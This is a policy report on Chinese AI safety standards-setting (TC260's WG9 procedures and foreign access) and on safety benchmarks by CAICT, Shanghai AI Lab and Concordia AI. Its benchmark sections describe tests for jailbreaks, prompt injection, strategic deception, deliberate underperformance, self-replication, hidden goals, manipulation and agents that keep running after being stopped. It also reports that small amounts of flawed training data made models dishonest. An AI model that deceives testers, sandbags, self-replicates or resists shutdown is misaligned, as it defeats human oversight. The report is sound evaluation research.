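None of these is a test for dangerous capabilities, although Zhou told the group's first meeting that it should be "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and exploring mutual recognition of evaluation results with other countries. No project on the list obviously needs a Western specialist in measuring deception or biological misuse, though the work on agents comes closest.

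SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) reports that WG9 had 89 member organisations in April. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended WG9's second plenary in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, about six weeks after the first meeting, and discussed 16 proposed national standards. Either the membership had more than doubled or WG9 was letting non-members attend. The difference matters to foreign organisations because attending a meeting doesn't give them the right to draft standards.

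### From proposal to published standard

TC260 has measures on who may draft its standards and how. SESEC (2019) posted them in English, and the committee may have revised them since. WG9's planned mandatory standard for AI agents is a good example of the early stages, because its public record runs from March to July 2026.

The CAC proposed the agent standard, and China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, leads the drafting. The standard would cover agents that use other software on a person's behalf, whether they run on phones, computers or wearable devices, or in the cloud. WG9's members heard about the project at their first meeting, in Zhuhai on 31 March. SESEC reported a debate over whether the standard should be mandatory, because the definition of an agent was unclear, the technology was immature, and some stakeholders worried that early binding rules would hold back innovation.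 SESEC did not name the objectors, so some may have been foreign members.

Outsiders know about this discussion largely because SESEC attended. The agenda that SESEC (2026) published sorts WG9's projects into proposals, working drafts, drafts for comment and translations, but projects are still easy to lose track of. The agenda lists a "Basic Specification for Agent Security" among the proposals and "General Security Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Agent Application" among the drafts, while SESEC's account of the meeting uses a third English name for the mandatory standard. Anyone following that standard from abroad needs its Chinese title, 智能体应用安全基本要求, and would also have to watch WG8, TC260's data security group, which had its own proposal on how agents process data.

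An organisation that takes on a standard has 30 days to call for participants, through TC260's website and other channels. Only members of TC260's working groups may respond. The drafting group then meets at least once every two months. The leading organisation sends participants the text and the comments on it at least seven days before each meeting, and they reply at least three days before. If it sends the papers as late as the rules allow, participants have four days to respond, which is very little time for a subsidiary that has to translate a Chinese draft, send it to specialists at headquarters and agree on a position.

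The measures also treat a participant as having withdrawn if it changes its delegates more than three times or if its delegates miss two meetings in a row. The leading organisation has to record the comments it receives, deal with them and discuss them with whoever made them, and it sends the minutes to the working group. The measures do not require it to publish any of this, so outsiders can't see which arguments a drafting group heard or why it rejected them.

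The working group votes on drafts before they go out for public comment. At WG9's third plenary, on 18 July at Shanghai AI Lab, member organisations voted on whether to release six guidance documents on the safe use of AI in broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services, according to Sina's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026). This self-published post on a Chinese news portal describes public comment as the next step but gives no vote count. The meeting also discussed progress on the agent standard, which the post still describes as mandatory, so the objections in March had evidently not changed that.

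Public comment is the first stage at which someone outside the working group can respond to a full text. For example, TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a January 2026 draft available on its website, contains the general principles of a guide to the safe use of AI. It names 22 drafting organisations and about fifty individual drafters, so a commenter can at least see which institutions to approach. The organisations include CESI, information centres of the health and education ministries, two state-owned banks, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. All 22 are Chinese, though the list ends with "and others". These sectors also overlap heavily with those of the six documents that WG9 voted on in July, so a reader of the January draft could have anticipated them.

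After the comment period, the leading organisation has the participants test whether the standard works in practice and sends a report to TC260's secretariat, which CESI hosts. For a standard on testing AI, this trial could be more informative than the comments, because an assessor who had to build a question bank or switch off a misbehaving agent would soon find which provisions were vague or impractical. But the measures assign this trial to the drafting participants and do not require TC260 to publish the report.

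The Standardization Administration of China then adopts and publishes the finished national standard (Zhu, *China's Approach to AI Standardisation*, 2024). In 2018, the Washington think tank CSIS wrote in *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China* that TC260 could not issue mandatory standards on its own authority, and that China had to disclose them to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Because the agent standard is mandatory, other governments may therefore get a formal chance to respond to it that they would not get with a voluntary one. As an indication of timing, WG9's leaders expected in April 2026 that the group's other mandatory project, on anthropomorphic services, would be approved for publication a year later.

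### Who can become a member

Chinese law encourages companies, public organisations and research institutes to take part in standards work. Zhu, a researcher at the University of Turku in Finland, traces this wording to the 2017 revision of the Standardization Law. The provision does not distinguish between Chinese and foreign-owned companies, but it only encourages participation and does not give companies a right to a seat in a particular drafting group.

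WG9's call for members requires applicants to be companies, universities, research institutes or other bodies registered in China as legal persons, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership*. They must also work in the group's field and accept TC260's articles of association and working group rules. The published conditions don't restrict who owns an applicant, so Microsoft's Chinese subsidiary can apply on the same terms as Baidu. Its American parent company can't apply, and neither can a university in Britain or a nonprofit in California, even if it has expertise in testing models.

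China's standards committee for integrated circuits set a condition similar to WG9's when it sought experts for a group on AI chips. SESEC reported that the experts had to hold positions in organisations registered in China.

SESEC gives five examples of foreign-invested members of WG9, so there may be more. The five are the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Dell, Siemens, Amazon's cloud business and Fujifilm's office equipment business. None is mainly an evaluation organisation. Microsoft is probably best placed to bring in Western test methods, because it develops AI models itself. But a company's delegate represents a business that has to comply with the resulting standard, and may care more about a workable deadline than about whether a test measures the right thing.

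### Ten years of foreign membership

In January 2016, TC260 began a new term with 81 members, up from 48, and gave four foreign companies full membership at committee level for the first time, according to *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation* by USITO, which represents American technology companies in China. The chair was a deputy head of the CAC, and the seven vice-chairs were government officials, including some from the police and industry ministries and the State Secrecy Bureau.

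The change became widely known in August, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and IBM, which had previously only observed, could now help draft rules. CircleID's *China Taking Steps to Show it is Responsive to Foreign Concerns* (2016) quotes the Journal's account, which relied on people familiar with the discussions and described the change as an attempt to ease foreign worries about China's cybersecurity controls. Telecompaper's *China cybersecurity body welcomes foreign tech companies* (2016) reported that Microsoft and Cisco had confirmed they were members. IBM and Intel could not be reached.

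Although they were members of TC260, Microsoft, Intel and IBM were publicly and formally opposing China's new cybersecurity law by December, according to The Washington Times (2016). Critics thought the law could be used to make companies hand over source code to prove that their products were secure.

Sixteen foreign companies belonged to TC260 through its working groups by 2018. CSIS called their admission an important breakthrough because it let them join some discussions and keep up with plans, but judged their influence limited. Domestic companies and the secretariat did the core work. Foreign participants told CSIS that TC260 accepted their comments only when they didn't seriously obstruct its agenda.

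CSIS described a case involving the Trusted Platform Module, an international standard for security hardware in computers. Chinese versions required certain cryptographic algorithms based on Chinese technology, and an initiative sought to make them interoperable with the international standard. WG7, which had foreign members, stopped the initiative by a vote, but TC260 then took the matter up in WG3, the cryptography group, which did not admit foreigners.

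There is no public evidence that TC260 has done the same with an AI standard. It could, since WG8 also works on agents and on AI users' personal information. The foreign members would also struggle to win a vote in WG9. If each organisation has one vote, the five named companies had about 6 percent of the votes in April 2026, so they would need many Chinese members to vote with them to block anything.

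Zhu describes a Chinese AI standards system in which companies lead and the state guides, and argues that Europeans are wrong to imagine a government simply giving orders. This is partly compatible with CSIS's findings, because the companies that lead can be Chinese. However, Zhu states that all the organisations that drafted the national AI standards then in force were academic research institutes or private companies. That is no longer true, and may never have been. CNCERT helped draft GB/T 45654, the 2025 standard for testing generative AI, and the agent standard began with a proposal from the regulator and went to a state-owned company.

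The foreign names on WG9's list are fairly weak evidence of "growing international engagement" in Chinese AI standards, although SESEC takes them as a sign of it. Foreign companies were already on TC260's lists when CSIS warned that their presence could become "increasingly symbolic". Better evidence would be a foreign company named as a drafter of an AI standard, or a published reply to a foreign comment.

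American companies are still asking for more of a say. In its 2026 white paper, the American Chamber of Commerce in China (AmCham China) urged the government to consult foreign companies more widely in emerging fields such as AI, according to Caixin Global's *US Firms in China Face Rising Compliance Burdens, AmCham China Says* (2026). AmCham China's *2026 China Business Climate Survey Report* (2026) lists unfair treatment in market access as a major concern for 55 percent of respondents, and for 88 percent in technology and research. When the chamber asked what would make policies work, 54 percent chose equal treatment with domestic companies, 43 percent transparency and 37 percent fair participation. The survey covers business in China generally, so it doesn't show how many companies have tried to join a drafting group and failed.

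### Routes for a company, an official and a researcher

Foreigners' access to a TC260 standard depends on who they work for and how far the standard has got.

| Stage | Company with a Chinese subsidiary in WG9 | Foreign standards official | Researcher with no Chinese entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Can discuss it as a member | Can sometimes attend | Can read any titles that others publish |
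| Drafting | Can answer the call for participants | No seat | No seat |
| Vote to release the draft | Votes as a member | No vote | No vote |
| Public comment | Can comment | Can comment | Can comment |
| Trial of the standard | Takes part if it joined the drafting group | No role | No role |
| Approval | No clear role for working group members | Government may respond through the WTO if the standard is mandatory | No role |

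The subsidiary has the greatest advantage before the draft is published, when the definitions and basic approach are still open. A member of the agent drafting group could argue over what counts as an agent. Someone who reads the published draft can make the same argument, but by then the drafters have written the other provisions around their definition.

The Seconded European Standardisation Expert in China (SESEC), Betty Xu, is the clearest example of a foreign standards official. The European Commission, the European Free Trade Association and the three European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) pay for the SESEC project, which dates from 2006. The expert promotes European and international standards in China, works to improve contacts with Chinese officials, and gathers information for European organisations on Chinese rules.

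At TC260's standards week in spring 2026, SESEC took part in the opening plenary and in all or part of four of the nine working group meetings, including WG9's. It joined WG5 and WG7 for only one item each. The meetings it listed do not include the cryptography group's. SESEC had followed a similar week in July 2025 at SC42, the general AI subcommittee, and prepared detailed reports on the working group discussions for European organisations. This work gives Europeans unusually early notice of Chinese plans. But an official who attends as a guest can't vote on a draft, and the 2019 measures don't provide for guests in drafting groups.

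Officials also meet outside the committee. SESEC's *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai* reports that CEN took part in a forum on AI standards that CESI hosted there on 17 July 2026. Li Tieyan, a vice-chair of the European standards body ETSI's group on securing AI, was one of the speakers on international trends at the TC260 plenary in March. Li works for a Chinese company, Huawei, as its chief AI security expert.

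In the United States, the nearest counterpart to SESEC is the American National Standards Institute's (ANSI) China programme, which is twenty years old and includes an annual visit. In July 2026, ANSI (2026) collected members' comments on a draft Chinese standard on how industry associations should write their own standards. It told members that they could also write directly to China's market regulator or to the secretariat of the responsible committee. This shows that foreign organisations can comment on a Chinese national standard without joining the group that wrote it, although the draft was not about AI and came from a committee other than TC260.

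Commenting on a draft is the most dependable route for an independent researcher. A comment will probably have more effect if it is written in Chinese, names the provision and proposes replacement text that the drafters can use as it stands. Suppose a draft required agents to have an emergency stop but didn't require a test of whether it worked. A researcher could run 50 tasks on a freely available agent, press stop halfway through each one, and count the runs in which a process the agent had started kept going after the agent stopped. If that happened in 12 runs, the comment could report the result, describe the setup and suggest wording for a test. This would be much more useful to the drafting group than a general warning about loss of control.

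Researchers can also contribute through existing members. A university or laboratory in WG9 can include a foreign co-author's findings in its own contribution to a drafting group. Expert meetings are another route. On 18 July 2026, the day of WG9's third plenary, the China AI Safety and Development Association held a closed-door dialogue in Shanghai on evaluation, standards and cooperation, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Some of the people who write standards work for the association's member institutions, so such conversations can reach them. But a comment made at such a meeting enters the drafting record only if a member submits it, and the foreign guest may never learn whether anyone did.

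Translations make it easier to follow what TC260 has already decided. WG9's March agenda included two translation projects on the security of training data for generative AI, one of which concerned GB/T 45652, a national standard published in 2025. But an English version that appears after a standard is final comes too late for comments, so foreign researchers who want to influence a draft still have to read it in Chinese or find someone who can.

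### Whether a foreign comment has changed an AI standard

No public record shows that a foreign comment has changed any of TC260's AI standards, but it may have happened. Drafting groups don't have to publish their discussions, and a company that persuaded TC260 to drop a requirement might prefer not to publicize it.

The nearest case predates the generative AI standards. CSIS reported that TC260 had apparently deleted a source code requirement, late in drafting, from a standard for judging whether computer processors were "secure and controllable". CSIS also described an unspoken agreement to leave such requirements out of most standards. Foreign companies had been complaining about source code since at least 2016, so they may well have influenced the deletion. But CSIS did not attribute it to a particular comment, and warned that vague language on testing could still lead to demands for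 the code.

TC260 revises its AI drafts, as it did with GB/T 45654, but it is not known whether a commenter asked for any of those changes. Chinese companies, officials and the committee's own experts all had chances to ask for them, and most had better access than a foreigner.

The reason for revising the standard on anthropomorphic services is better documented. WG9's members discussed the standard in March 2026 and raised problems with over-reliance on AI, the protection of children, and users' control over deleting what a system remembers about them. In April, the government issued the regulation that the standard is meant to support, and SESEC expected significant revisions to bring the standard into line with it. The CAC had published a draft of the regulation in December 2025, three months before WG9 existed. A foreign expert who wanted to change the substance of the standard might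 have done better to comment on that draft.

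## CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT, the industry ministry's institute, writes its own questions and tests models from many companies, whereas TC260's standard has each developer write the questions and test its own model. CAICT has published results since April 2024, more regularly than any other public tester of AI safety in China. But it rarely says which model got which score, and it keeps its question bank closed, so outsiders can check very little. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and other frontier risks to the benchmark, but the results known since then don't cover them.

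### From product testing to safety testing

CAICT began testing other organisations' AI products in 2018, well before ChatGPT, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes. In 2021 a laboratory inside CAICT tested 107 products and services from more than 60 companies. Much of this early work measured usefulness, such as how well a system translated. By March 2024 CAICT had evaluated more than 60 large models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu and Zhipu.

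CAICT's testing platform, Fangsheng, still covers both usefulness and safety, so a company that advertises a good CAICT result may mean only that its product works well. The AI Safety Benchmark began as a separate project and is now Fangsheng's safety component. CAICT released the current version of Fangsheng with Tianjin University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, a state-backed research institute) and a national laboratory. SESEC's *Standardization at China Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA)* (2024) reported that Fangsheng had 5.5 million test items in 260 datasets.

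CAICT finds participants through the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), which dates from 2017 and had 1,102 Chinese and foreign members in late 2024. CAICT runs the secretariat and develops the benchmark with the alliance's safety governance committee. Companies take part voluntarily. Several experts quoted in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* said commercial motives were an important reason, since a good score helps persuade customers. Companies probably also want to stay on good terms with CAICT because it is the ministry's institute.

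### The first round, April 2024

The benchmark's bank contained 400,000 Chinese-language questions across text, images and video. The first round used 7,343 questions, less than 2 percent of that number, in twelve categories:

- ethnic, religious and gender bias
- personal information, corporate secrets and intellectual property
- pornography, violence, and "public order and morality"
- dangerous chemicals
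- psychological pressure
- "anti-human tendencies"

CAICT tested eight models, ranging from 6 billion to 72 billion parameters. Seven were Chinese, including Alibaba's Qwen1.5, Zhipu's ChatGLM3 and Shanghai AI Lab's InternLM. The eighth was Llama 2, from the American company Meta. Anyone could download Llama 2, so CAICT did not need Meta's help to test it.

Each model got two scores. The Responsibility Score is the share of questions that the model answers accurately and appropriately. The Safety Score is the share that it either answers that way or refuses. A model that answers 700 of 1,000 questions well, refuses 200 and answers 100 badly scores 70 percent for responsibility and 90 percent for safety. A model that refused everything would score 0 percent for responsibility and 100 percent for safety, so readers can compare the two scores to identify models that score well on safety only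 by refusing questions. TC260's standard needs two extra question banks to identify such models.

The gap between the two scores is the refusal rate, which doesn't show whether the refusals were right. If the definitions are taken literally, a model's responsibility score falls when it declines to explain how to make a poison. The score would be more informative if CAICT separated the questions a model should refuse from the rest, as TC260 does.

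If CAICT spread its questions evenly, each category had about 610, while some categories in TC260's test need only 20. A score of 90 percent in a category of that size, 610 questions, would have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points.

In August 2024 CAICT added attack methods to the benchmark. These include jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, and prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the material a model reads. The results for the last quarter of 2024 covered seven language models and nine models that handle both images and text, all under such attacks.

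### Hallucination and code in 2025

CAICT's first results of 2025, published on 8 May, covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods as fact. All fifteen models had hallucination rates above 10 percent, and the rates varied widely, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. ChinAI is a newsletter by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI. The 10 percent figure is hard to interpret without seeing the questions, because even a good model will make many mistakes on obscure or misleading ones. The results are more useful for comparing the fifteen models with each other than for comparing them with models in a foreign test.

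CAICT's evaluation of coding models is much more informative. It came out in July 2025, and the full results followed in a report on 24 November. CAICT tested fifteen open-source models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. The models had to write code from a description, rewrite existing code, and explain code in words. CAICT looked both for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as help with malware. *AI Safety in China #24* gives the main figures:

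| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Writing code from a description | Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts; 9.5% of outputs needed no changes to do real harm |
| Resisting advanced prompt attacks | Models refused less than 40% of the time |
| Rewriting code for a malicious purpose | Models resisted 53.7% of the time |
| Explaining code | Some errors, but less potential for misuse |

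CAICT rated one of the fifteen models a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. Only four models were rated controllable or low, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been rated medium or high.

A success rate of 32.7 percent for non-experts is worrying, but there was no comparison group working without a model, so it is unclear how much the models contributed. The models are also well over a year old, so the figures are probably a poor guide to current ones.

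The November report contains other findings that are harder to use. CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company, found that 6 percent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk", because a model can give an acceptable answer after writing unacceptable reasoning. It also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced 200 percent more harmful content under attack. The rate therefore tripled, but it could have risen from 1 to 3 percent or from 20 to 60 percent.

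AI Safety in China concluded that the results published in 2025 covered less than the 2024 framework, since they dealt only with hallucination and coding security. Ding had come to a similar conclusion in mid-2025, but withdrew it in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* after finding the coding tests. The withdrawal seems too generous, because although the coding tests went deeper than anything CAICT had done in 2024, the published results no longer covered bias, psychological pressure or "anti-human tendencies".

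CAICT's own priorities may explain the choice. The November report ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rates loss of control a medium-to-low priority because CAICT considers it very severe but unlikely in the near term. The report does not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance. It also observes that Chinese and foreign benchmarks use similar methods, but foreign ones concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

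### Version 2.0 and the missing frontier results

Less than three months later, on 10 February 2026, CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. It kept the existing tests of content, attacks and applications, and added tests of frontier safety, of safety in sectors such as energy, finance and transport, and of agents and the platforms that run them. The frontier safety tests include self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

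The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on a user's own device, such as a phone. AI Safety in China reports that the agents rarely generated harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. For instance, an agent might decline to write a threatening message but forward someone's private photos when told to. A test that checks only the agent's words, such as TC260's, would probably miss this.

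In March CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for assessments in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. ChinAI highlighted several of the announced tests, including those for the security of coding models, AI features on smartphones, the trustworthiness of development platforms, and how autonomously AI writes code. AI Safety in China noted that the categories planned for the first half of the year covered only part of version 2.0, and that it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest.

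On 5 November CAICT published the results of a test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It examined whether models kept to the facts, to their own judgement and to their principles. Sina's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026) reports that 26 models gave in to the user 9.4 percent of the time on average, and the worst did so 25.5 percent of the time. The average is misleading because fourteen models were above 10 percent and eleven were below 5, with only one in between. Some developers have evidently dealt with the problem and others haven't, but the published figures don't show which.

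CAICT's test dealt with sycophancy, which is related to deception, since a sycophantic model may contradict its own earlier answers. But flattering users is a different problem from misleading testers to avoid being shut down. CAICT therefore has no known published results for any of the four frontier categories almost ten months after announcing them, though it may have tested some privately. The 2025 coding evaluation is the closest thing to a frontier misuse test in its public record, and it predates version 2.0.

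The sycophancy test also followed a 2026 framework for evaluating AI safety in the sectors the industry ministry oversees. If CAICT keeps using that framework, foreign researchers may find it a better guide to future rounds than the benchmark's own list of categories.

### Three benchmarks, one kept up

In mid-2025 Ding checked what had become of three Chinese safety benchmarks. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* found that only CAICT's was still getting regular updates.

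| Benchmark | Developer | First released | State in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperCLUE-Safety | SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmarking group | September 2023 | Last updated January 2024 |
| Flames | Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University | November 2023 | Last updated December 2023 |
| AI Safety Benchmark | CAICT and AIIA | April 2024 | New results every quarter |

Ding thought "abandoned" was probably too harsh. SuperCLUE had worked on a separate security benchmark with a police ministry institute in December 2024, and developers can run some benchmarks themselves without any announcement from the organisation that made them.

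A research group has less reason to keep updating a benchmark after publishing it, while testing is part of CAICT's regular business and the alliance supplies it with participants. But an old benchmark that researchers can run may be more useful to an outsider than a current one that they can't. However, because Flames has been available since 2023, newer models may have seen its questions in training.

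CAICT may soon have competition from within its own ministry. In July 2026 another ministry institute, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, according to the South China Morning Post's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. TC260's GB/T 45654 also lists 31 risks in five categories, so the new benchmark will probably follow that list and leave frontier risks to CAICT.

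### Anonymous scores, closed questions and CAICT's several roles

A clear reason for anonymity is that CAICT depends on volunteers, and a company that expected to see its name next to "high risk" would have good reason to stay away. Without anonymity, the companies whose models are most worth testing might be the first to drop out.

But anonymity also lets companies advertise good results and keep quiet about bad ones. Outsiders can't follow a model from one round to the next or tell whether a company has kept its promises. In early February 2026, for example, 13 Chinese companies signed AIIA-led safety commitments on agents. CAICT's tests of on-device agents could have shown whether the signatories did better than other companies, but only if CAICT had named the companies it tested.

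SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 Chinese releases and counted only safety results that could be matched to a specific model, so an anonymous CAICT score would not have counted. It found no safety disclosure for 813 of the releases, according to China Economic Review. CAICT's extensive testing therefore adds little public information about individual models.

The argument for anonymity is much weaker for open-source models, which CAICT can test without the developer's consent. CAICT could name those models and keep the others anonymous, though it might lose some goodwill among companies that offer both kinds.

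CAICT's decision to keep its test questions private is easier to justify, because it prevents developers from training their models on them, which is a problem with TC260's test.

Without sample questions, outsiders sometimes can't tell what a test measures. In 2024 the benchmark's "AI consciousness" heading included a subcategory called *quanli suqiu* (权利诉求). *Chinese AISI Counterparts* translates this as "appeals for rights", but raises the possibility that it was a misprint for "power-seeking", because the Chinese words for "rights" and "power" sound the same and CAICT's graphic contained two other typing errors. Ding translated it as "Appeal for power". Testing whether a model asks for legal rights is very different from testing whether it tries to gain power, and two or three sample questions would have shown which one CAICT meant. CAICT could publish a few questions from each category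 after every round and replace them with new ones.

CAICT's other roles are a further reason for outside checks. It convenes the industry through AIIA, helps write the standards, and tests the alliance's member companies. BAAI helped release Fangsheng and had its own model, AquilaChat2, in the first round. These overlaps are useful in practice because the people who write a test method learn quickly whether it works, and companies are more willing to hand over a model to an institute they already know. But CAICT needs the same companies to come back next quarter, which gives it a reason not to embarrass them.

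CAICT doesn't appear to go easy on the industry as a whole in its published results. It rated eleven of fifteen coding models a medium or high risk and named the three companies that made them. If CAICT is lenient, it would more likely be in choosing what to test and publish, and outsiders can't see how it makes that choice.

### What a foreign researcher can do with it

Reading the results is the easiest option, and ChinAI and AI Safety in China cover many of them in English. AIIA's standards work can also give some warning of what CAICT will test. The alliance was exploring the security of coding models in early 2024, according to *AI Safety in China #10*. SESEC reported that by November that year the alliance's plans included a specification for evaluating code security and another for agent platforms. CAICT published its coding results eight months later and added agent platforms to the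 benchmark in February 2026.

Replication is harder, but researchers can reproduce the design of the coding evaluation with their own questions. A team could ask, say, 50 people with no programming experience to request attack code from the same open-source models, and run the code on an isolated network. If 15 percent of the attempts produced working code, compared with CAICT's 32.7 percent, the gap could come from the questions, the people or the definition of "working". The team would learn more by checking whether the same models did worst in both tests, since a ranking depends less on how hard the questions are. This would require scores for each named model, so the missing model names are a bigger obstacle here than the unpublished questions.

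Some of CAICT's research is open to ordinary scrutiny. A team from Alibaba, CAICT and Nanjing University presented *Chinese SafetyQA*, a benchmark of short factual questions about safety, at a leading international conference on language technology (Tan, Zheng et al., 2025). CAICT has also worked with researchers at Nanjing and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities to disclose and patch a vulnerability in OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026. A foreign security researcher could examine such a patch without access to any question bank.

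The March 2026 invitation to submit models was to Chinese companies. CAICT has tested a foreign model, Llama 2, but this does not show that a foreign developer can request a test. Joining AIIA might make that possible, because the alliance accepts foreign members. SESEC recommends that Europeans talk to the alliance and even take part in it, both to learn about Chinese standards early and to bring European ideas into them.

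CAICT's best-documented cooperation with an outside organisation is with Concordia AI, which also works with many foreign experts. In March 2024 the two organisations were collecting examples of good practice in frontier AI safety from Chinese companies and universities, according to *AI Safety in China #13*. The topics included model evaluations, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and protecting model weights. Later that year Wei Kai, director of CAICT's AI research institute, presented the benchmark at a Concordia AI forum in Shanghai. A foreign evaluator without contacts at CAICT could reasonably start with Concordia AI.

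AIIA may also be cooperating more closely with foreign testers. SESEC wrote in 2024 that AIIA was working with AI safety institutes in Britain and Singapore on trusted AI, risk management and the mutual recognition of benchmarks. SESEC named no joint test or agreement, so the work could be anything from a shared project to a few meetings.

Foreign researchers can also reach CAICT by publishing. Its 2025 governance report cites a jailbreak study from CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre, and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's list of common vulnerabilities in language models. ChinAI points out that the report's four authors have ties to CAICT, AIIA and the industry and police ministries. An openly published test method that works on Chinese models could well reach the people who design CAICT's next round of tests.

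## Frontier risk tests by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI have published results on frontier risks since 2025 and, unlike CAICT, they name the models they test. Many of their methods are foreign. Shanghai AI Lab runs some of its tests on software from the UK AI Security Institute, and most of the benchmarks in Concordia AI's first results come from the United States. Anyone can download the software and benchmarks, so neither organisation needed an agreement with a foreign institute to use them.

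### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

In July 2025 the two organisations published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for developers with no legal force. It covers six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the risks, evaluating them, reducing them and governing the whole process. Shanghai AI Lab's web page for the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* sorts the risks into four domains according to where the danger comes from:

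- misuse, where someone uses a model to do harm
- loss of control, where a model tends to undermine human control or people gradually give up oversight
- accidents, where an operator makes a mistake or a model misjudges a situation, for example in a power station
- systemic risks, where institutions fail to keep up with the technology as it spreads

The framework has two kinds of threshold. A *red line* is an unacceptable outcome, such as a model that enables a mass-casualty attack. A *yellow line* is an earlier warning, based on a concrete scenario that could lead to such an outcome. Each scenario covers the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the capability the model would need. For a cyber attack, the environment might be a set of anonymously rented servers, the threat source an attacker with some knowledge of hacking, and the necessary capability the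 ability to find a flaw in a company's network and write code to exploit it.

Testers then place the model in a zone. A model that crosses no yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it normally and keep monitoring it. A model that crosses a yellow line but no red line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development or deployment until the risk is reduced.

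This is harder to apply than TC260's pass mark of 90 percent. If a model solves 16 of 40 hacking challenges, someone still has to judge whether it could carry out the attack in the scenario, and two careful testers could disagree. But a developer can learn from the zones what to do next, which isn't possible with a percentage alone.

### The first results

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) applied the framework to 18 models available by 10 July 2025 and found that none crossed a red line. Nine of the models were American, eight came from Alibaba or DeepSeek, and one came from the French company Mistral.

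| Risk area | What the laboratory looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking challenges; attacking without human help | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Appearing to share the developer's goals while pursuing others | All green |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; underperforming on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
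| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Correcting laboratory protocols; answering hazardous questions | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone |

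(Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer.)

The green result for uncontrolled AI research is based on a test for hidden goals during a model's development. Many Western evaluators would expect that heading to cover whether a model can do AI research well enough to speed up its own improvement. The test did not measure this, so a model could be excellent at research and still be rated green.

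The laboratory deliberately left the biological and chemical result inconclusive, saying it would need detailed threat modelling and a deeper assessment before claiming more. It did not assign collusion a zone because it considers collusion a systemic risk, which testers can't assess from a model's capabilities alone.

The laboratory also found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually declining among newly released models. So a model could be in the green zone for cyber offence and still be less safe than its predecessors.

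### Version 1.5

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the newest version of the technical report, is dated 15 February 2026. It covers 13 models, eight Chinese and five American, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. It updates five of the seven risk areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion. Neither this version nor the first includes any of Shanghai AI Lab's own models, and version 1.5 also includes none from DeepSeek.

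**Cyber offence.** The laboratory expanded PACEbench, its test of whether an agent can carry out a whole attack, by 17 scenarios to 32. It also tested agents on CyBench, an American benchmark of hacking competition tasks. The agents quickly solved easy and moderately difficult tasks but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). They usually succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at finding and fixing their own errors. These results cover models available by January 2026, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

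Liu and colleagues found that further training on data with 1 to 5 percent flawed examples was enough to make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. TC260's standard lets up to 4 percent of sampled training items contain risks it lists, which falls within this range. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since TC260 counts mainly illegal or harmful content across all the training data, while the laboratory used flawed examples in a later stage of training. But the result is a reason to doubt that a small percentage of bad data is always harmless.

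In the persuasion test, ten models tried to change the opinions of other models. Newer reasoning models were much more persuasive than the previous generation, and a proposed training method cut the opinion shifts by up to 62 percent. The training seems to make a model harder to persuade, so it could protect one company's purchasing agent from another company's sales agent, but it probably wouldn't protect a person talking to a manipulative chatbot.

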